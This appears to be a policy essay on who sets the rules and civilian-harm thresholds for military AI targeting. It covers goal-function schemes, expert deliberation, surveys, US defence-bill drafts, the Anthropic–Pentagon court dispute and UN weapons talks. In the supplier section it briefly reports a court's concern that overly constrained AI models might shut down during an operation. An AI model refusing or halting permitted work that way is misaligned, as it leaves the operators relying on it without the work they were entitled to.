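Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018), in *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, argue that nobody can write a procedure for every situation a machine might face. Even 20 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways. They propose that people instead give the machine a goal function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome and includes rules, norms, constraints and moral values. The machine then looks for the action with the best outcome.

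Kester and four colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have worked out a military version. In the scheme of Elands, Huizing and colleagues:

1. The legislature sets an ethical goal function, which includes the laws of war and preferably applies to every operation.
2. The government and military authorities set the strategic goals and the ROE for a particular mission.
3. The commander turns these into a mission goal function, with a weight for each goal.
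4. The system predicts the results of possible actions, selects the best and explains it to the commander, who can approve or veto it.
5. Courts judge any unlawful acts, and people keep revising the ethical function as society and technology change.

The simplest such function is a weighted sum,

$$G(o)=\sum_i w_i\,g_i(o)$$

where $g_i(o)$ measures how well outcome $o$ serves goal $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that goal. The weight on civilian harm would do the job of λ in the strike-selection model. A parliament could debate it for months, and no programmer would have to guess it. Elands and colleagues also expect better military results. Staffs now tend to measure effort, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped, whereas a goal function would make them specify how each action serves the mission.

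Legislators would have to decide how a system should handle uncertainty, as well as set its weights. Suppose two attacks on a depot are equally likely to succeed. The first will kill four civilians. The second has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 10 per cent chance of killing 20, because people may be using a shelter next door. A system that minimises expected deaths would choose the second attack, with two expected deaths, while one that minimises deaths in the worst case would choose the first. Elands and colleagues mention both methods as available algorithms, but choosing between them is as much a moral decision as choosing a weight.

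Under the scheme, anyone who intervenes against a plan derived from the goal functions is accountable for disregarding the limits that the legislature or the military authorities set, and may have to answer to judicial authorities. I think this rule is right for an officer who orders an attack the function ruled out, but bad for one who stops an approved attack because children have walked into view, since it makes letting the machine carry on legally safer. Arkin's design handles this better. It let one person stop the robot but required two to make it fire after a refusal.

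### What a fixed function misses

Elands and colleagues want the system to decide as qualified people would if they had enough time and information. But there is no single decision for it to copy. When researchers asked academics how many civilian deaths an attack on a headquarters could justify, even the middle half of their answers spanned a tenfold range.

Majority voting does not always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three parties of equal size vote on three proposals, which give priority to foreign civilians (C), to the country's own soldiers (S) or to a quick end to the war (W). The first party ranks them C, S, W, the second S, W, C and the third W, C, S. Two parties out of three then prefer C to S, two prefer S to W, and two prefer W to C. Every proposal loses to another, so the winner depends on the order of the votes. Aliman and Kester's *Moral programming* proposes a flexible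 moral "meta-model" for societies whose members disagree. Flexibility makes it easier to change the function later, but someone still has to choose which function to use now. Parliaments make such choices when they pass budgets. Those who lose the vote need a way to reopen the decision.

Elands and colleagues want states to publish the ethical function so that campaigners, allies and courts can inspect it, but enemies could also use it to manipulate targeting decisions. If the weights show that destroying a mortar never justifies killing more than five civilians, the enemy can put its mortars beside shelters with six civilians in them. A state could publish the principles, the procedure and the names of those responsible while keeping the numbers secret, though outsiders could then check much less.

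Unforeseen cases are another problem. *Fully Autonomous AI* discusses the gap between a fixed, measurable quantity and the more abstract goal it stands for. Twenty weights can cover a million situations only if each fact is assumed to count the same regardless of the others. But a man with a rifle may signal a threat at a roadblock and only celebration at a wedding where guests fire into the air. Engineers could add a term for each of the 190 pairs of facts, but they couldn't add one for a fact nobody thought of. Schwarz makes a similar complaint about considerations that have no place in the system.

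These problems would rule out a function that nobody may change, but Werkhoven and Kester allow theirs to be revised. Revision between missions can correct a bad weight, but too late for the people bombed because of it. During a mission, the function therefore needs constraints as well as weights, and a rule for passing unfamiliar cases to a person. Elands and colleagues call it an interesting option to hard-code some rules, such as the ROE, as "red lines", and accept that the system might then choose a lower-scoring plan. They acknowledge that their claims for the whole scheme still need testing.

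### What happened when experts deliberated

People often find it hard to put their values into words because, as Heijnen and colleagues note, their first judgement of right and wrong is partly emotional. Value deliberation tries to help by having people discuss the values behind the options before they choose one. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried it online with experts on autonomous weapons and published the results in 2022. Of the 33 people invited, 14 took part, in groups of six and eight, and 12 gave usable answers. They came from the Dutch defence ministry, research, policy and industry, with one from a campaigning or aid organisation.

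In the scenario, an armed autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. Before the session, participants wrote down an advantage and a disadvantage of each possible response and ranked the responses. During the session, they marked which of 16 listed values each response promoted or threatened, discussed these, ranked the responses again and compared the results.

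| What the aircraft does | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers, warns them and does nothing more | 1 | 1 |
| Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Also identifies three enemy members by their faces with 99 per cent confidence, and asks permission | 3 | 3 |
| Recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
| Also identifies the faces with 99 per cent confidence, and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
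| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

Only the two automatic attacks changed places, and most participants said they had not meant to change their order. This result is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that discussing values changes what people find acceptable. No comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion, and if the scores were close, one or two people could have caused the swap.

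The discussion was more informative than the ranking. A computer-vision expert thought 99 per cent confidence was too uncertain and no improvement, while military participants thought it made the system more reliable. They may have been thinking of different quantities. If the figure applies to each face separately and the errors are independent, the chance that all three identifications are right is only 97 per cent. An engineer who had just collected votes for "99 per cent" would have missed this. Participants also noticed that the list of values left out distinction, necessity and precaution, which are central to the law.

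The method has other limits. The researchers wrote the options beforehand, so nobody could propose pulling the soldiers back. They also found that the two sides' positions on these weapons were too far apart for discussion to help them understand each other's arguments. A staff could use such a session to find out what people disagree about, but someone would still have to make the decision.

### From a value to a test

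Engineers cannot test a word like "safety". Value-sensitive design is a family of methods for building moral values into a product from the start instead of checking the finished product against them, and Boshuijzen-van Burken has written a primer on applying it to autonomous systems for defence. Designers can turn a value into a norm, which tells people what to do, and the norm into a requirement, which specifies what the system must do. Here is an invented example:

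| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Value | Protecting civilians |
| Norm | Do not attack a building without knowing who has recently gone in |
| Requirement | The software does not send a strike for approval unless it has a view of every known entrance less than ten minutes old |
| Test | Testers enter 500 strikes with old, missing or wrongly dated images, and the software must hold back all of them |

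The chain also works upwards. If a pilot asks why the software is holding back a strike, the answer is that it has no information about who has entered the building. A pilot who knows can supply that information.

Each step leaves something out. The norm covers only one way of protecting civilians, and the requirement does not help a family that has been inside since the day before. A developer may also find that the drone cannot see the back door, and be tempted to change "every known entrance" to "every visible entrance". This would change whom the rule protects, even though it looks like a technical fix. Heijnen and colleagues insist that developers should not make such choices, and want a procedure for referring these decisions back to the people who set the requirement.

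### What does the public think?

A government that wants its military software to reflect the public's values could survey the public. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying potential targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

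People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous system lowest, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) An autonomous weapon for offensive use would probably have scored lower.

The best predictor of support was a favourable view of AI in general. Each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI. A hawkish view of military force was the next best predictor, at 0.17. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together, though it clearly lowered support for the autonomous weapon. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may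 want their own side to have a dangerous technology if its adversaries do, but a single survey cannot test that.

An engineer could not set a threshold from these answers. Two people who both give target identification a 5 may have very different error rates in mind, such as one wrong target in ten or one in ten thousand, because the question doesn't specify a rate. The survey's measure of AI's benefits also included economic growth and helping parties communicate with voters. In a deliberation, somebody could ask how economic growth is relevant to choosing targets. Poll respondents never have to defend their opinions or learn the drawbacks of acting on them.

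Other researchers tried something in between with 1,980 Australians in 2023. Participants designed two autonomous systems on a budget that covered at most about a quarter of the available options, and explained their choices. For an armed drone, 40 per cent paid for video recordings of its bombings, but only 28 per cent for human-assisted decisions. For a submarine that clears mines, 61 per cent wanted it to ask permission when it was less than 99 per cent certain, and 31 per cent left it fully autonomous. Many who chose the recordings wanted to check what the drone had hit, or to prove a war crime. Asking about human control would not have revealed that they wanted this safeguard. The prices affect such results, though, and participants never heard each other's arguments.

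### Secrecy, urgency and the people who are absent

Wider participation meets obstacles in military AI that it would not meet in town planning. Mahr (2026), in *Rethinking participatory technology assessment in security governance*, names secrecy, appeals to urgency, and the gap in knowledge between insiders and everyone else. The paper's main example is the 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven. More than 3,100 employees signed a letter and Google left the project, which continued without it. Neither the Pentagon nor Congress held a public assessment at the time. The employees had influence only because Google depended on its reputation and their skills, and ordinary citizens lack that leverage.

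Mahr reviews several reforms. Advisory boards with security clearance could examine real projects, but confidentiality may weaken their criticism. Outside experts and campaigners could advise parliamentary committees in hearings closed to the public. Citizens' forums could discuss hypothetical cases, but their influence on policy is uncertain. Independent ombudsmen and regular public reports would be smaller steps. Some efforts have been more open, such as the Asser Institute's public consultation on principles and values for military AI.

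The forums look the most promising for setting thresholds, because they need no secrets and can meet in peacetime. Citizens can discuss how long a force should wait for a second look at a building without knowing which drone it would use. The forums' influence would be less uncertain if the officials who draft the ROE had to answer their recommendations in writing. A commander can't reasonably call a meeting while a launcher is preparing to fire, so the ministry should address the subject in the years beforehand.

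None of these reforms includes the people who live near the targets. Jungherr and colleagues' survey did not cover active conflict zones. About a third of the Delft participants had seen war or been in a conflict zone, but that is different from living near a target. Heijnen and colleagues write that designers are not used to involving citizens in the mission area.

Any goal function "set by society" has a serious problem, because the society that sets it is usually not the one that gets bombed. If a looser rule would save two soldiers and kill ten more foreign civilians, the soldiers' fellow citizens could approve it in a fair vote. IHL limits what they may choose but still leaves them wide discretion. Nobody can hold a consultation in an enemy city, but a military staff could ask refugees from the area, aid workers and people who recorded casualties in earlier wars. They may know that families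 go home at dusk to feed their animals, or shelter in stairwells hidden from drones. They cannot consent on anyone else's behalf, but they can object, and the staff can be required to reply.

### A record for one threshold

Whatever the method, someone should be able to find out later why the software contains a particular number. This invented record covers the ten-minute limit from the design example.

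| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Setting | No planned strike on a building in the northern district if the last view of any known entrance is more than ten minutes old |
| Who chose it | The force commander, on 3 March, within a range of 5 to 30 minutes approved by the defence minister |
| Reason | Going from 5 to 10 minutes allows many more strikes for little added risk, and going from 10 to 30 does the opposite |
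| Evidence | Two weeks of drone video of 2,000 buildings in February, during a curfew, and the planners' flight schedules |
| Objections | A former aid worker in the district wanted 5 minutes. An air planner wanted 30, because drones overhead can warn the enemy |
| Not covered | People already inside, tunnels, and urgent strikes, which have their own rule |
| Reconsider | After 90 days, or at once if the curfew ends, displaced families arrive, the software changes, or civilians have entered unseen before more than three of the last 60 strikes |

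The reason rests on these figures, which assume that every view is as old as the limit allows:

| Limit | Strikes possible, out of 100 planned | Chance that a civilian enters unseen | Strikes with an unseen arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 | 1% | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 85 | 2% | 1.7 |
| 30 minutes | 95 | 6% | 5.7 |

Moving from 5 minutes to 10 allows 25 more strikes and adds about one strike in which someone arrives unseen. Moving from 10 minutes to 30 allows only 10 more strikes and adds four in which someone arrives unseen. These figures do not prove that 10 minutes is right, and the aid worker could fairly reply that one more family is too many. But anyone who disagrees can see what the commander knew and which part of the reasoning to dispute.

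Suppose that after 60 strikes, investigators find that civilians had entered unseen before five of them. The February figures implied about one such case, and if they still held, the chance of five or more would be less than 1 per cent. The curfew had ended, and nobody had told the targeting staff. Engineers calculate that the limit would have to fall to about two minutes to bring the risk back to 2 per cent. That is outside the range the minister approved, so the commander cannot enter it. Planned strikes on buildings in the district stop until the minister approves a new range or the staff find a better way to watch the doors.

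## Who has the authority to set the rules?

In that invented record, the commander could not go below the minister's range, and nobody disputed the minister's right to set it. In practice, authority over military AI is less settled. In the United States, the president and the defence secretary issue the rules of engagement and the policy on autonomous weapons, Congress can write limits into law, and the companies that supply AI models attach conditions to their use. Other states want an international instrument. These rules bind different people, and some are much easier to undo than others.

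### What the executive can change by itself

ROE are orders, so a president or defence secretary can loosen them without asking Congress. Early in 2025, according to press reports, Hegseth eased the limits on air strikes and commando raids outside recognised war zones and widened the range of people whom forces could target. That September he told generals and admirals that American forces do not fight with "stupid rules of engagement". The speech itself did not change any orders, and the standing ROE are secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much more the new rules permit.

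Faster software creates pressure to loosen the rules further. Suppose a staff proposes 100 strikes a day and expects no civilian deaths in 60 of them, one to five in 30, and more than five in the other ten. If strikes above a cut-off of zero expected deaths must go to a higher commander, that commander has to consider 40 a day. Raising the cut-off to five reduces this to ten. If new software produces 1,000 proposals a day with the same mix, the commander faces 400 decisions under the first cut-off and 100 under the second. Raising the cut-off then looks like good management, even though neither the value of the targets nor the number of people living near them has changed.

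In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Although such an order can move money and staff, it cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

Directive 3000.09 is also the Pentagon's own policy, and an update was pending in July. A small change in wording could alter which weapons need senior review. For example, if a new version let operators "select" a model of tank instead of one particular formation, an unchanged missile that searches for any tank of that model would no longer need that review. A later defence secretary could reverse the change just as easily.

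### What Congress would add

So far, Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information about what it is doing. The 2026 defence act has a section on waivers of the senior review, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable AI provisions. The 2027 bill could go much further.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, but would also turn the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a legal duty and spell out part of what it means:

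- Operators must be able to supervise a system, and to intervene or shut it down.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must let people take manual control.
- Controllers must receive enough data to monitor the system.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it uses to select targets.
- It must operate within international law, the ROE and Pentagon policy.

The duty to keep records may be the most useful item. If it covered software like Maven, investigators of the Minab strike could establish whether the program had recommended the school or only displayed it. A stand-alone Senate bill on GovInfo, with very similar wording, would also require records of what the operators did, detailed enough for someone to review an attack afterwards.

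That bill's wording on manual control is weaker. It requires a fail-safe for systems that an enemy has jammed or deceived, but only "when appropriate given system design". A developer could argue that manual control is not appropriate for a drone designed to fly without a radio link, which is the kind an operator is least likely to be able to stop.

The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters. If operators stop 29 of every 30 mistaken attacks, recording near misses gives developers 30 cases to study instead of one. They would then be much more likely to notice a pattern, such as most of the cases involving water tankers.

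The draft would ban all use of AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban is easy to write because it requires no weighing of harm against advantage. But the draft would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill. A president could therefore order a launch against targets that a program had chosen and still comply with the rule.

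The text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. It also includes parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is ambiguous, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without having judged it.

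The senators wrote requirements themselves, but the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would order the Pentagon to revise its own policies, including Directive 3000.09. The revision would have to cover testing, human involvement, auditing and the rapid re-approval of changed systems. It would also have to cover AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine links this to lawmakers' concern about AI that generates target lists. The House draft would therefore bring decision-support systems under the policy but let the Pentagon decide how strict it should be. A law with the House's scope and the Senate's requirements would be stronger than either draft.

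On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its version of the bill, short of the 60 votes needed to proceed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released a final text, as Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on standards for autonomous weapons against small drones and on autonomy in uncrewed ships. Committee proposals often change or disappear at this stage, so the June drafts show only what each committee wanted. The final text will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

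A statute would stay in force after a defence secretary who opposed it had left office, but it would need enforcement. American courts have generally refused to review individual military strikes, so Congress would have to rely on hearings and its control of funding. The Senate draft requires the operational test office to check AI systems against adaptive enemies, but the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress accepted the cut, the office would have few staff left to run the required tests.

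### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for various military operations in 2024, according to a court order that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War since September 2025.) Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans.

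Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The war with Iran, in which the military used Claude as part of Maven, began a day later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "supply chain risk", and officials then gave the department at most 180 days to remove it.

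The Pentagon's case rested partly on an earlier incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that the incident raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

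Hegseth had used two different laws against the company, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco (27 August) | Appeals court, Washington (25 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A narrower procurement law | A supply-chain security act of 2018 |
| Result | Struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |
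| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its views on AI safety | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
| What the government may do | Stop buying Claude | Exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found "unlawful retaliation". The appeals court did not disagree with her reading of the narrower law, but held that this reading did not govern the broader law.

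The appeals judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 act, which covers the risk that someone may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that the motive is irrelevant and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do whenever it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that the same list of verbs includes "sabotage". She thought Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, which would not include a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract.

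On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse thought the court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open that month, according to Krumins and Ligon's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

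### Should a supplier be able to rule out lawful uses?

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, stated the government's position in a post quoted by MeriTalk, writing that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president, Congress can investigate a defence secretary, and a court martial can try an officer. None of them can hold a supplier to account in the same way for its judgement about when force is justified.

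There is also the practical argument that a commander has to know before an operation whether the software will work during it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and make an operation fail. If a staff used five models from five companies, each with its own exclusions, it would in effect have five extra sets of ROE that no commander had approved. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the San Francisco court gave this uncertainty too little weight.

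Anthropic's main argument about weapons is that AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous ones. Makers of other products routinely set such limits without claiming authority over their customers, as engineers do when they set a five-ton limit on a bridge that army lorries use. Reliability also affects whether a use is lawful. An autonomous attack that would be lawful with a program that rarely mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may be indiscriminate with one that often does. The maker may know more about those errors than the customer, so its warning remains relevant even if the contract allows "all lawful uses".

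But this argument supports only some refusals, and perhaps only for a time. Suppose one version of a model mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a launcher, and a later version one in 10,000. A company that excluded the first version as unreliable would need new evidence to exclude the second on the same grounds. Without it, the company's objection to the use would be moral. Anthropic's other prohibition, on domestic surveillance, rested on a moral objection from the start, because the company considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights however well the software works.

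The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses that Anthropic had excluded. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want AI for weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If that was true, the exclusions would have restricted the department little at first. They could have mattered later, because the two sides might have disagreed about how much human involvement was enough, and each wanted its own answer to prevail.

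Parts of this question can be separated. The maker and military testers can both investigate how often a model errs, which is a question of fact. The people who decide how many errors are acceptable in an attack are making a decision about lives, and they should answer to the public for it. The company decides whether to supply the model at all. Even opponents accept much of this last point. Thayer agrees that a company may decline the government's business, and Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

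Whether the government may do more than stop doing business with a company remains in dispute. The majority thought that Hegseth was entitled to a "clean break", because examining every contractor's every use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation. If she is right, companies will have a reason not to disclose their products' weaknesses, which commanders need to know about more than anyone.

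### What other suppliers accept

A company's refusal covers only its own product. When Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over the work. Google also promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons but dropped the promise in February 2025.

OpenAI removed a blanket ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. In February 2026, within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, it announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon may use them for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's exclusion, this one depends on Pentagon policy, and Directive 3000.09 does not forbid autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so a later, looser directive would not widen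 the permitted uses. If so, a private agreement could keep a version of the policy in force after the Pentagon had replaced it.

In November 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, although its general licence still prohibited military use. Because users can download the models and run them on their own machines, Meta cannot switch them off in the middle of an operation, but it also cannot see a forbidden use or withdraw a faulty version.

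### How Britain sets its policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British defence ministry's policy, allows AI in weapons but rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry decides what is appropriate in each case. In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined, partly because it thought a definition might hamper it in negotiations.

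Another British directive, issued in 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, not only to weapons. It therefore covers decision-support systems, as the House committee's proposal in Washington would. But ministers can rewrite both British documents without a vote in Parliament, so these documents are closer in authority to Directive 3000.09 than to a statute.

### What states can agree together

An international agreement could bind several governments at once. States have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already prohibits blinding laser weapons. Most proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions on the rest, but states disagree about which weapons to ban.

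In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently foresee, and all those that target people. Its proposal would allow other autonomous weapons within limits on targets, time and area. China also separates acceptable from unacceptable weapons, but its 2022 working paper defined the unacceptable ones very narrowly, as weapons that are lethal, operate without any human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2023 the United States, Britain and five other states proposed draft articles based on existing international humanitarian law, which would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

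Applied to three invented drones, the proposals would probably give these results.

| Drone | ICRC | China | United States, Britain and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks men whose faces match a list | Banned, because it targets people | Permitted with conditions, if someone can stop it | Permitted with conditions, if forces can use it lawfully |
| Attacks rocket launchers in one valley for half an hour | Permitted within limits | Permitted with conditions | Permitted with conditions |
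| Attacks anything that moves, keeps learning, and ignores every order to stop | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Hardly any army would want the third drone, so banning it alone would achieve little. The important disagreement is over the first drone. A rule against targeting people would be easy to state, and reviewers could apply it without judging how accurate the face recognition was. But it would also forbid some attacks on soldiers that are lawful today, a large concession to ask of states that expect to fight an enemy with more troops.

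Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, raised procedural objections, and has long said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, according to Jurist. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 members. But the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

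The compromise instructs the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a legally binding agreement in 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules.

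The experts can make progress on the wording, since they have already agreed on a definition. But the same states can block a protocol in 2028, and they have no obvious reason to change their minds after two more years of drafting. Supporters could then take the text elsewhere, as other governments did when they negotiated treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty binds only the states that join, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

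Even a binding protocol joined by every major power would leave a large gap, because the experts' definition covers weapons that can engage a target, and neither Lavender nor Maven does that. Unless states widen the talks, any new rules specifically for software that proposes targets will have to come from national policy and legislation, often written by the same government that uses the software.
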